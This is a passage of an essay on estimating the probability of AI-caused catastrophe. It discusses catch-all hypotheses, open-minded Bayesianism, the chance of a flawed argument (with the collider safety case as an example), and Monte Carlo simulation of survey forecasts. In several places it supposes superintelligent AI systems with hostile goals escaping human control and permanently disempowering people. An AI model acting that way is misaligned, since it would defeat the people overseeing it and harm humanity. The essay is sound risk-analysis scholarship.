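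Jackson and colleagues divide the available data into experiments, historical records and expert judgement, and find problems with each. Benchmarks can show that an AI system has an ability but not how often people would use it to do harm. Incident reports often leave out whether AI contributed. Experts also need data to judge well, and few understand both AI and the field in which it might cause damage. These problems are worse for loss of control than for cyberattacks, where analysts have detailed records of how human attackers operate.

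With no existential catastrophes to test a model against, analysts can vary the uncertain inputs and see which ones change the result, but a model can be wrong even if its result barely changes. Kasirzadeh wants researchers to validate models of feedback with historical data and controlled experiments. That may be feasible for parts of her scenario, such as blackouts spreading through a power grid or automated traders amplifying a market crash. It is much harder for the step that would make the catastrophe existential, a permanent worldwide collapse.

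## Allowing for unlisted possibilities and a mistaken model

Bayesian networks and simulations of feedback can connect the parts of a model, but they contain only the parts the analyst thought of. Grossi uses the term "state-space uncertainty" for doubt about whether a model includes every relevant possibility. This doubt matters for the survival-story model because the chance that all four stories fail equals P(doom) only if there is no fifth way to survive and no other way to be destroyed.

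People have often failed to foresee the uses of a new technology. Grossi notes that engineers developed the steam engine in the eighteenth century mainly to pump water out of flooded mines. Lasers now carry telephone calls through optical fibres, but Grossi notes that Bell Laboratories at first refused to seek a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in the telephone business.

### A catch-all for other ways to survive

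The usual remedy is a catch-all hypothesis, an extra entry for everything not listed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne briefly suggest adding one for other survival stories. This makes the list of ways to survive complete by definition, but the estimator must then assign a probability to an entry whose contents are unknown.

Grossi starts from the moderate optimist, whose 50% for each of the four listed stories gives a P(doom) of 6.25%. Giving the catch-all a 50% chance as well halves the total:

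0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 3.125%

Suppose the catch-all contains four separate survival stories, and the optimist gives each a 50% chance too. There are then eight layers, and P(doom) is 0.5⁸, or 0.39%. Nobody knows how many stories the catch-all contains, so Grossi sees no sensible basis for giving it a number or even a range. He calls this the no-calibration problem. He concludes that P(doom) probably has no number or range of its own either, and that an estimator can state it only conditionally on some value for the catch-all.

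An optimist who learns that the catch-all contains four equally promising stories can avoid the drop to 0.39% by giving each story about a 16% chance of success, which keeps the catch-all's overall chance at 50%. Giving each one 50% would raise the catch-all's chance to 93.75%, and merely thinking of four stories doesn't justify that increase. Grossi's claim about ranges is also too strong for this example. Another way to survive can only reduce the risk that all the stories fail, so an optimist who trusts the four original numbers still knows that this risk is between 0 and 6.25%.

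Grossi's other objection, the unknown-relations problem, is harder to answer. Even if the four listed stories face independent challenges, nobody can tell whether undescribed stories do too. The undescribed stories might fail together, or for the same reasons as the listed ones.

In the hard and easy worlds from the discussion of shared causes, all four layers fail 32.8% of the time. When they do, the world is almost certainly hard, so a fifth layer of the same kind would probably fail too. Adding it reduces the risk only to 29.5%, rather than halving it. With eight layers the risk is still 21.5%, about 55 times Grossi's 0.39%, although each layer on its own has an even chance of working in both calculations.

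### Unlisted routes to catastrophe

A catch-all for unlisted survival stories can only lower the estimated probability of catastrophe. The estimate still needs a term for routes to catastrophe that none of the listed stories would block, such as the nuclear war over AI that Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge. This is the extra term introduced earlier with that example.

The table shows both adjustments for four of the imaginary people in the survival-story paper. It gives unlisted survival stories a 50% chance of success and again assumes a 2% chance of doom when at least one story succeeds. Both figures are illustrative.

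| | Listed stories only | With unlisted survival stories | With unlisted routes to catastrophe as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 0.005% | 2.0% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| Alignment fan | 21.6% | 10.8% | 12.6% |
| Pessimist | 65.6% | 32.8% | 34.1% |

An unlisted survival story helps only if all the listed ones fail, to which the strong optimist gives a 1 in 10,000 chance, while an unlisted route to catastrophe adds risk in all other cases. Allowing for both therefore raises the strong optimist's estimate about 200-fold and nearly halves the pessimist's. For the moderate optimist, the two adjustments would cancel out if the chance of catastrophe despite a successful story were about 3.2% instead of 2%.

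### Wider categories and the party analogy

Dung argues that it doesn't help to replace a catch-all with listed categories defined broadly enough to cover everything. He imagines a world in which many superhuman AI systems keep one another in check, even though some may have goals hostile to people and be outside all human control. He compares this balance to why no human has yet destroyed humanity. One person lacks the power, and a large group with that aim would be hard to organise.

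Oversight could be defined broadly enough to include this scenario, but a 50% chance of success would then be too low if the estimator chose it with only human inspectors and off switches in mind. Suppose rivalry between AI systems would save humanity in 30% of the cases where inspectors and off switches fail. Broadly defined oversight then fails 35% of the time instead of 50%, and the moderate optimist's P(doom) should be 4.4% instead of 6.25%. The estimator can make this correction only after thinking of the scenario.

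Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add Dung's scenario as a fifth survival story, but find it hard to judge how safe such a world would be. Suppose each superintelligent system has a 30% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many and they bargain peacefully, the aligned ones get about 30% of the world's resources and humanity survives on that share. But the systems might fight instead, the hostile ones might find it easy to kill everyone despite the others, or safety measures might make the aligned systems weaker. Adding the story to the list therefore still leaves its probability very uncertain.

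Cappelen and colleagues doubt that missing stories would change their estimate much, and they explain why by comparing the problem to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. The host lists the obvious reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and estimates the chance of each, given that the earlier ones don't happen. If these chances are 10%, 5% and 5%, the friend has an 81% chance of coming. A reason the host hasn't thought of, with a 2% chance, would lower this only to 80%. The method works because the host understands why people miss parties.

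Whether AI is like the party depends on how often people in a similar position have been surprised. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), a book about reasoning with unknown possibilities, considers how people seem to learn when they are likely to have overlooked something, even though they cannot know what it is. A host who has heard dozens of excuses knows how often one was unexpected. A builder can add 15% to a budget for unforeseen problems because earlier projects also ran over. Past surprises can therefore be enough to estimate the probability of a set of scenarios, which also answers Dung's claim that nobody can do this without some concrete idea of what the set contains.

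There are no earlier cases of a civilisation living alongside superintelligent machines. The closest precedents are other new technologies, where Grossi's examples suggest that surprises are common. Dung found a plausible missing story in a short commentary, which also counts against the analogy. But Cappelen and colleagues may be right that they have not overestimated the risk by much. Even if unlisted stories had a 50% chance of saving humanity when the listed ones failed, P(doom) would only halve, and expert forecasts differ by far more than a factor of two. However, the analogy puts no upper limit on the risk from unlisted routes to catastrophe.

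### Writing down the missing scenarios

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) contrasts AI with medicine. A regulator who suspects that a drug damages the liver already knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. Medicine needed more than a century to develop the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make this possible. With the most advanced AI systems, analysts cannot list the harms whose probabilities they want to estimate, and the paper argues that probability then loses much of its meaning.

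That is true of a model built from specific routes to catastrophe, but less so of a direct forecast. A forecaster can give a probability that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 without listing all the ways it might happen, as participants in forecasting tournaments have done. But a forecaster who can't describe most of the routes has little basis for the number.

Analysts who rely on past disasters are also likely to underestimate the worst ones. Carpenter and colleagues call this the Lucretius problem, a term they take from Nassim Taleb for the belief that nothing can be worse than what has already happened. They sort possible events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. They propose a deliberate effort to imagine events in the third group before they happen.

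Carpenter and colleagues want teams to write detailed scenarios about AI, such as a terrorist using an AI system to make a nerve agent. Insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine and publish the results, and the process would then repeat. The proposal is based on an exercise in which the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked each insurer to estimate its losses from a similarly detailed scenario, a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium about 10 kilometres downwind, even though nothing like it had ever happened.

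The effect on a risk estimate can be large. Suppose past AI accidents happened once every ten years on average and cost $2 billion each, for an expected loss of $0.2 billion a year. A team then describes a disaster that would cost $500 billion, and underwriters expect it once in 200 years. This adds $2.5 billion a year to the expected loss, so an analyst who looked only at the past would have missed more than 90% of the total.

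Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that, under their assumptions, repeating this process gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than relying on history alone. They also expect the process to reduce exaggerated fears, since underwriters can give a very low probability to a frightening but implausible story. They recommend keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other.

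The result is only as good as the underwriters' judgement. Insurers have claims records for car bombs and contaminated buildings, but not for an AI system that escapes human control. No insurer would survive an extinction to pay claims. The underwriters may also commit the conjunction fallacy when a scenario is very detailed.

Scenario writing can, however, give some evidence about the size of the catch-all. Suppose 100 teams each write one scenario independently, and 20 of the scenarios are of a kind that no other team thought of. The next team then has roughly a 20% chance of writing another new kind, so the list is incomplete. If every kind had appeared several times, the list would look much closer to complete. Neither result would account for possibilities that nobody can imagine.

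### Revising probabilities when a new hypothesis appears

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising beliefs, doesn't provide a way to add a new hypothesis to the ones a forecaster is already considering. A forecaster using it starts with a probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. If the probabilities of the listed hypotheses add up to 100% at the start, any unlisted hypothesis has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it because zero multiplied by any number is zero.

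In 1970 the philosopher Abner Shimony proposed including a catch-all hypothesis without assigning it a probability. The catch-all can't be tested against the evidence, because "something else" doesn't make any particular observation more likely than another. A fixed probability would also put later hypotheses at a disadvantage. If the catch-all starts at 10%, the probability of each new hypothesis has to come out of what remains of that 10%, so later discoveries start with ever smaller probabilities however plausible they are.

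Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this idea into a formal theory called open-minded Bayesianism. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the forecaster takes it out of the catch-all, decides how plausible it would have seemed at the start compared with the others, and then applies all the evidence collected so far. The probabilities of the old hypotheses stay in the same proportion to one another.

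The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* mention the discovery of a new disease, which doctors add to the possible causes of a patient's symptoms. Suppose a doctor is considering diseases A and B, which are equally common. The patient's symptoms appear in 2% of people with A and 1% of people with B. Researchers then identify disease C, which is half as common as either but produces these symptoms in 40% of people who have it.

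| Disease | Relative frequency | Chance of these symptoms | Probability before C is known | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2% | 66.7% | 8.7% |
| B | 1 | 1% | 33.3% | 4.3% |
| C | 0.5 | 40% | Not listed | 87.0% |

The doctor gets the last column by multiplying each disease's frequency by the chance of the symptoms and rescaling the results to sum to 100%. A is still twice as probable as B, but C is now far more probable than either because of symptoms the doctor observed before anyone had heard of C. These figures assume that the patient has one of the three diseases. If there is a chance t that the cause is something else, the overall probability of C is 87% × (1 − t), but the theory does not specify t.

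A forecaster can use the same method to compare explanations of how AI might cause a catastrophe and decide which deserve the most attention. The method does not produce an overall P(doom), because that depends on the catch-all. Open-minded Bayesianism therefore supports Grossi's view that such a model can give only a conditional probability.

Under suitable conditions, ordinary Bayesians are guaranteed to reach the true hypothesis with enough evidence, if it was on their list at the start. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that Wenmackers and Romeijn's version of the method loses this guarantee, and offers a modified version that keeps a form of it. The loss matters little for forecasting extinction, where enough evidence will never arrive. A more practical danger is that people can design a new hypothesis to fit old evidence. A story about AI written today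 can account for everything that has happened so far, so its fit with past events is a poor reason to believe it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Someone deciding on a policy may still need an overall probability, which has to allow for the list or some other part of the argument being wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) give a formula for this in *Probing the Improbable*. They point out that a reported catastrophe risk of one in a billion is really an estimate of the risk assuming the report's argument is sound.

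Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. If X happens, it happens either with a sound argument or with a flawed one, so:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

Applying the chain rule to each term gives:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), which is one in a billion. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, so the total is about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, it would almost certainly be because the argument was flawed.

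Flaws are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many mistakes never lead to a retraction. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which helps keep it hot.
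- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the reactions of one form of lithium.
- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Such flaws differ from uncertainty about a model's input numbers, which an analyst can explore by trying other values. Varying the values for the lithium reactions that the Castle Bravo designers had included would not have revealed the one they had left out.

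### The Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes protons together at high energies. Before it started up in 2008, some people feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the planet into more of itself.

Physicists had studied the same kind of danger for an earlier collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have struck the Moon and stars for billions of years without destroying them, often at higher energies than any machine can reach. But a strangelet made this way would move very fast, so it would be much less likely to react with ordinary matter than a slow one made in a collider. In 1999 Dar, De Rujula and colleagues therefore looked at collisions between cosmic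 rays in free space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets made there, and newly forming stars would eventually absorb them. Using estimates of how often stars explode, they calculated that the risk of the collider making a dangerous strangelet was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues note that if each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk.

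The Brookhaven safety case did contain a flaw. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival does not show that survival was likely. They corrected for this using evidence about when planets form and put the risk at less than one in a trillion per year, so the correction did not make the collider look more dangerous.

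In the main safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three arguments that any black holes it made would not destroy the Earth. First, the black holes would quickly evaporate. Second, if the theory behind that was wrong, they would probably keep an electric charge, in which case similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth without harming it. Third, if that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues consider this much safer than relying on one argument, because a disaster would require all three to fail.

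Ord and colleagues still did not think the study should settle the matter. The end of the world would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought it overconfident to assume such a low figure without a specific argument for it, and called for further analysis by a group that included non-physicists.

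The collider has run for years without destroying the Earth, but this is little evidence of who was right, because a safe record was almost certain whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

Critics could object that this reasoning would apply to everything, not just colliders, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and readers should accept the original estimate of one in a billion, the remaining 10% chance that one in a million is right would bring the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

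### A flawed model of AI risk

The strong optimist's four safety layers give a P(doom) of 1 in 10,000. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the theory behind this model is adequate, a 97% chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and a 99% chance that the calculations are correct. Multiplying these gives about a 95% chance that the argument is sound and a 5% chance that it is flawed. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% when the argument is flawed, then:

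P(doom) = 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0051, or about 0.51%

This is 51 times the model's answer, and more than 98% of it comes from the second term. The total depends almost entirely on the guess about what happens if the argument is flawed:

| Risk of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall P(doom) |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.015% |
| 1% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.51% |
| 50% | 2.5% |

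More work on the layers makes little difference to the overall estimate. If better evidence reduced the model's answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, the overall estimate would fall only from 0.51% to 0.50%. Halving the chance of a flaw in the model would reduce the estimate from 0.51% to 0.26%.

No formula gives the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The estimator can reasonably use the probability they would have given without the argument. For the collider this could be very low, because physicists had no strong independent reason to expect a disaster. For AI, the median expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100. An estimator who adopts 3% gets an overall P(doom) of 0.16%. But this estimate then depends on the kind of judgement that Narayanan and Kapoor say has no adequate basis, and that the estimator built the model to improve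 on.

A flawed argument can still give the estimator some information. A mistake in one layer's probability may change the answer only slightly, just as correcting the Brookhaven argument did not make the machine look unsafe. The formula is most useful if "flawed" means that the argument no longer gives any reason to trust its conclusion. An estimator who counts every small error as a flaw should use a higher probability that the argument is flawed, but a lower risk of catastrophe if it is.

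The formula has much less effect on moderate estimates. With the same 5% chance that the argument is flawed and 10% risk if it is, Carlsmith's original figure of about 5% would rise only to 5.25%. The formula lowers very high estimates. If Soares's 77% had a 20% chance of resting on a flawed argument, and the risk would then be 10%, the overall figure would be about 64%. Claiming near-certainty of doom therefore requires as much confidence in the argument as claiming near-certainty of safety.

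A second argument can reduce the effect of flaws if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Suppose two arguments both put the risk at 1 in 10,000, each has a 5% chance of being flawed, and either one is enough if it is sound. If their flaws are unrelated, both are flawed only 0.25% of the time. If the risk is 10% when both are flawed, P(doom) is 0.035%, compared with 0.51% with only one argument. But if the second argument is flawed half the time when the first is, because both assume, for example, that safety tests reveal what AI systems will do after release, P(doom) is 0.26%.

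## Replacing single inputs with distributions

Someone who accepts a model's steps may still not know what number to give each one. Carlsmith's range of about 1% to about 40%, for example, doesn't show how likely the values within it are. A more systematic method is to give each input a probability distribution, which weights every value the input might take, and use these to calculate a distribution for the answer.

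### Monte Carlo simulation

Analysts usually combine the distributions by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each input at random from its distribution, multiplies the values and records the product. After thousands of repetitions, the analyst can calculate what share of the products fall below 1%, above 50% or in any other range.

A small example has an exact answer. Suppose humanity has four layers of safety, and each layer's probability of failure is either 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chance and independently of the others. (In the hard and easy worlds described earlier, a common cause set all four values together.) There are 16 equally likely combinations:

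| Layers with a 0.9 chance of failing | Number of combinations | Chance that all four layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01% |
| One | 4 | 0.09% |
| Two | 6 | 0.81% |
| Three | 4 | 7.29% |
| Four | 1 | 65.61% |

The mean of the 16 results is 6.25%, the same as an estimator would get by using 0.5 for every layer, but the median is only 0.81%. Just one combination gives a risk above 50%, and it accounts for about two thirds of the mean.

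The mean and median differ because multiplying the inputs skews the results. Replacing a draw of 0.5 with 0.9 multiplies the answer by 1.8, while replacing it with 0.1 divides the answer by 5. One high and one low draw therefore give 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is less than the 0.25 from two draws of 0.5. Most combinations include at least two low draws and end up far below the mean, while the one with no low draws ends up far above it.

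A simulation only approximates these figures. Its mean would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points with 100 repetitions and about 0.2 with 5,000. More repetitions reduce this error but provide no evidence that 0.1 and 0.9 are sensible values.

### The Fermi paradox

The best-known use of this method in a debate about unprecedented events is in the debate over alien civilisations. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why, with so many stars in the galaxy, nobody had seen any sign of them. Researchers often use the Drake equation to estimate how many there should be. It multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the share of habitable planets on which life begins. Many of the resulting estimates are high, which makes the lack of any sign puzzling.

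*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using a single number for each factor. In its simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around any one star. If each factor is 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it contains none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the probability of an empty galaxy is 21.45%.

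The expected number of civilisations is still 100 in the second calculation, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But that 100 is now an average over possibilities ranging from galaxies with almost no chance of life to galaxies with about 51,000 civilisations, so an empty galaxy is unsurprising.

Sandberg and colleagues also applied the idea to published estimates of the real factors. They repeatedly picked one published value for each factor at random and multiplied the values to get what they call synthetic point estimates. These estimates had a mean of 53 million civilisations and a median of 100, and about 30% of them were below one.

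"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" bases the distributions in its main analysis on subjective judgement of the scientific evidence. Lumina, which makes the modelling software Analytica, rebuilt this analysis and found that the chance of humanity being alone in the galaxy depended heavily on the distribution for the share of habitable planets on which life begins. Two versions from the paper gave 48% and 84%, while distributions that Lumina considered less extreme gave as little as 17%. There was a serious possibility that humanity is alone in every case, but the simulation could not make up for the lack of evidence about how life begins.

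### Applying the method to AI

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), an essay by the health economist Alex Bates, used synthetic point estimates to calculate the risk from AI. Bates entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The fund put the risk at 15% if anyone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level abilities across most tasks. It had given 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its direction substantially.

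Bates searched two online forums for models that gave a probability for every step to catastrophe, and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that put different numbers into it. None quite matched the fund's question, so Bates surveyed readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk. For the survey, Bates assumed that someone would invent AGI, dropped Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, and separated AI that escapes control from AI that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. Of the 42 people who replied, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert.

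| Step, if the earlier ones happen | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly everyone permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
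| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the six steps** | **18.7%** | **29.6%** |
| **Answer when asked directly** | **23.2%** | **39.1%** |

The percentages for the steps are geometric means of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1/9. To combine two forecasts this way, an analyst multiplies their odds, takes the square root (or the 42nd root for 42 forecasts) and converts the result back to a probability. Forecasts of 1% and 10% combine to 3.2%, while their ordinary average is 5.5%.

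Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each took one answer to each of the six questions, possibly from different people, and multiplied them. About 51% of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Their geometric mean of odds was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline figure. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

The essay explains that the results are low because no later step can make up for one very low answer. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 5%. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and even a sixth answer of 100% cannot raise that total.

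This is correct, but it doesn't account for the whole fall from 18.7% to 1.6%. The ordinary mean of the 5,000 results was about 9.7%. Bates could have found this without a simulation, because multiplying the ordinary means of the six sets of answers gives almost the same figure. So about half of the original 18.7% disappears because the ordinary means of the answers are lower than their geometric means of odds. The remaining drop, from 9.7% to 1.6%, comes from summarising the results with the geometric mean of odds.

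### Which average to use

The geometric mean of odds has advantages over the ordinary mean for combining forecasts. On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, its Brier score was 0.116, slightly better than the ordinary mean's 0.122. It also gives the same result whether the analyst combines the forecasts before or after updating them on the same new evidence. Suppose two forecasters say 1% and 10%, and both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. The geometric mean of odds gives 25% in either order. The ordinary mean gives 37% if the analyst averages before updating and 31% if the analyst averages afterwards.

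*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an online post that also considers experts who say 1% and 10%, argues for the ordinary mean instead. (Averaging log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds.) The ordinary mean is right if exactly one of the two experts has the correct model and each is equally likely to have it. The probability is then 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10%, or 5.5%. The geometric mean can also give too much influence to one extreme forecast. If the lower forecast were one in a billion instead of 1%, the geometric mean of odds would fall to about 0.001%, but the ordinary mean would still be 5%. If one of two equally trusted engineers gives a bridge a 10% chance of collapsing, someone deciding whether to cross should not ignore that estimate because the other engineer is extremely confident the bridge is safe.

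The headline figure combines results from simulated worlds, not from different forecasters. If exactly one of these worlds is real, the overall probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean of their probabilities. In the example with four safety layers, that mean is 6.25%, so a ticket that pays $100 if all four layers fail is worth $6.25 on average. Combining the 16 results with the geometric mean of odds gives 0.88%. Someone who priced the ticket this way would sell it for 88 cents and lose more than $5 on average.

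Using the wrong average can also change a policy decision. The expected benefit of the earlier safety rule is 500 units times the probability of catastrophe, so if the rule costs 10 units, it is worth adopting when the risk is above 2%. The risk is below 2% in 11 of the 16 combinations, so the rule will probably cost more than it saves. But at the mean risk of 6.25%, its expected benefit is 31.25 units, more than three times its cost. A person who maximises expected utility would therefore adopt the rule, because the benefit in the dangerous combinations outweighs the cost in the safe ones.

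Bates accepts that people can dispute whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds, and says the essay is meant to move readers away from any single summary figure. The claim about 3% doesn't depend on the choice of average, since it concerns the share of simulated worlds below a threshold. But someone deciding on a single policy needs to ask a different question. Someone who takes the simulated worlds at face value can consistently believe both that the risk is more likely than not below 3% and that the probability of catastrophe is 9.7%.

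### Disagreement among forecasters

The spread of the simulated worlds is a questionable measure of uncertainty. Bates asked for one number per step, so the distributions show how much people disagreed with one another, not how uncertain each person was. If all 42 respondents had answered 50% to every question because they had no idea, the simulation would have put every world at 1.6%, with no spread. A few careless answers could also produce a wide spread on a question whose true answer is well known.

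The simulation also mixes answers from people with different views of the future. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps 10% and another gives each 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer from one of the two at random, the mean falls to 2.6%, because nearly all of the simulated worlds contain at least one of the first person's answers. This procedure makes sense only if the first person could just as easily be right about some steps and wrong about others. But a misunderstanding of how AI works would probably affect all six of a person's answers.

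Bates describes the method as "incredibly brittle" when inputs are correlated. In Bates's example, creating AGI by copying the human brain may also make it easier to give the AGI human values. When several readers raised this problem, Bates replied that the correlations between survey answers were modest, and that merging related steps still produced many low-risk worlds.

One reader suggested a comparison that shows even modest correlations matter. When Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers instead of mixing answers from different respondents, the ordinary mean was about 17.3% and the geometric mean of odds was 2.3%. Gaps in the survey data make the comparison with the simulation inexact, but mixing the answers seems to have cut the mean risk by nearly half. Bates did not think a change of this size mattered much when people's estimates differ by factors of ten or more. This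 reasonably supports the claim that many respondents' figures imply a low risk, but it does little to justify 1.6% as an estimate.

### Reversing the steps

An interactive Analytica model published in 2023 also applies distributions to Carlsmith's six steps. Users set the six credences with sliders or choose those of the researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. The model can also fit a distribution to the reviewers' answers at each step. When it starts from their median answers and adds the spread between reviewers, the resulting distribution gives about a 10% chance that the risk exceeds 17% and about a 5% chance that it exceeds 27%.

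The interactive model also includes considerations from outside the chain of steps, such as the poor record of past predictions of disaster, which counts against a high estimate, and the comparison with new species that displace old ones, which counts in favour. Users decide how much weight to give each relative to Carlsmith's steps. These additions make the model broader than Bates's, although the weights are as much a matter of judgement as the credences.

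Its builders found the same apparent benefit of ignorance as Bates. Starting from Carlsmith's 5%, they made all six distributions steadily wider, and the median risk fell to about 0.75%. The mean hardly moved. It dropped slightly because they kept the median of each input fixed, and would have stayed level if they had fixed the means instead. The reason is a standard formula for two uncertain quantities x and y, where E stands for the mean:

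E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

The last term, the covariance, is zero when x and y are independent, so greater uncertainty about them does not change the mean of their product as long as their own means stay the same. When x and y tend to be high together, the covariance is positive, which raises the mean of the product.

The builders call the apparent fall in risk an illusion, and show this with the reverse case, in which humanity survives only if four separate efforts all succeed. Suppose each effort has either a 0.1 or a 0.9 chance of success. The arithmetic is the same as for the four safety layers, but it now gives the probability of survival. The mean chance of survival is 6.25% and the median is 0.81%, so the mean P(doom) is 93.75% and the median is 99.2%. Uncertainty about the inputs lowers the median risk when catastrophe requires four failures and raises it when survival requires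 four successes, but doesn't change the mean in either case.

The Fermi result is not an illusion of this kind, because Sandberg and colleagues were estimating the probability that the galaxy is empty. That probability depends on how often the expected number of civilisations is very low, and wider distributions make very low values more likely. But the probability of AI catastrophe is the mean of the possible risks, so a wider distribution with the same mean gives the same probability.

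Bates also partly tested the choice of steps by merging some to leave four. Very low risks became somewhat less common, but the geometric mean barely changed. This offers limited reassurance because the shorter model still requires every step to happen and leaves out other routes to catastrophe. It also treats AGI as a single system that people either contain or don't. If developers built ten systems, each with an independent 1.6% risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 15%.

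Bates acknowledges these gaps and intended to examine the model's structure in a second essay. A reader objected that a model with many routes to disaster would have given a much higher figure. Bates agreed that the general risk of something going badly wrong because of AI is substantially above 1.6%, but said the estimate covers only the kind of catastrophe in the Future Fund's question.

### What a probability of a probability means

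Some readers objected that it makes no sense to give a 50% chance to the claim that the risk is 1%, because a person's credences should combine into one number. Bates answered with the example of a new homeowner who is told that the house has a 10% chance of catching fire each year. A builder then explains that houses wired by a bad electrician named Smith have a 50% chance of fire each year and all others have a 1% chance. If Smith wired about 18% of the houses in the area, the homeowner's overall probability is still 10%. But the homeowner now has a distribution over two risks, based on a fact that someone could check, which is who wired the house.

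Only the mean of the distribution matters for a single year, so a fair premium for one year's insurance would cover a 10% risk whether or not the buyer knows about Smith. Over several years, the spread matters too. If every house had a 10% chance of fire each year, the chance of at least one fire in five years would be 41%. With the two kinds of house it is only 22%, because most houses are nearly safe and repeated fires happen mainly in Smith's. Each year without a fire also makes it less likely that Smith did the wiring. An estimator who converts a yearly chance of AI catastrophe into a figure for the century has to allow for the same effect.

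It is less clear what fact would distinguish a world with a 1% risk from one with a 50% risk in Bates's simulations. Suppose two respondents both say there is a 50% chance that people will fail to contain a dangerous AI system. One thinks the outcome will depend on luck. The other thinks containment is either almost certain to work or almost certain to fail, depending on technical facts that are still unknown. The survey records the same answer for both, although research could greatly change the second respondent's estimate and would barely change the first's.

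If a distribution is tied to facts that people can discover, an analyst can use it to calculate how much discovering them would be worth. In the safety rule example, a government that had to decide immediately would adopt the rule and expect a net gain of 21.25 units. If it could first learn which of the 16 combinations was real, it would adopt the rule only in the five dangerous ones and expect a net gain of about 26.5 units. The information is therefore worth about 5.2 units to the government, which could not have calculated this value from the 6.25% mean alone.

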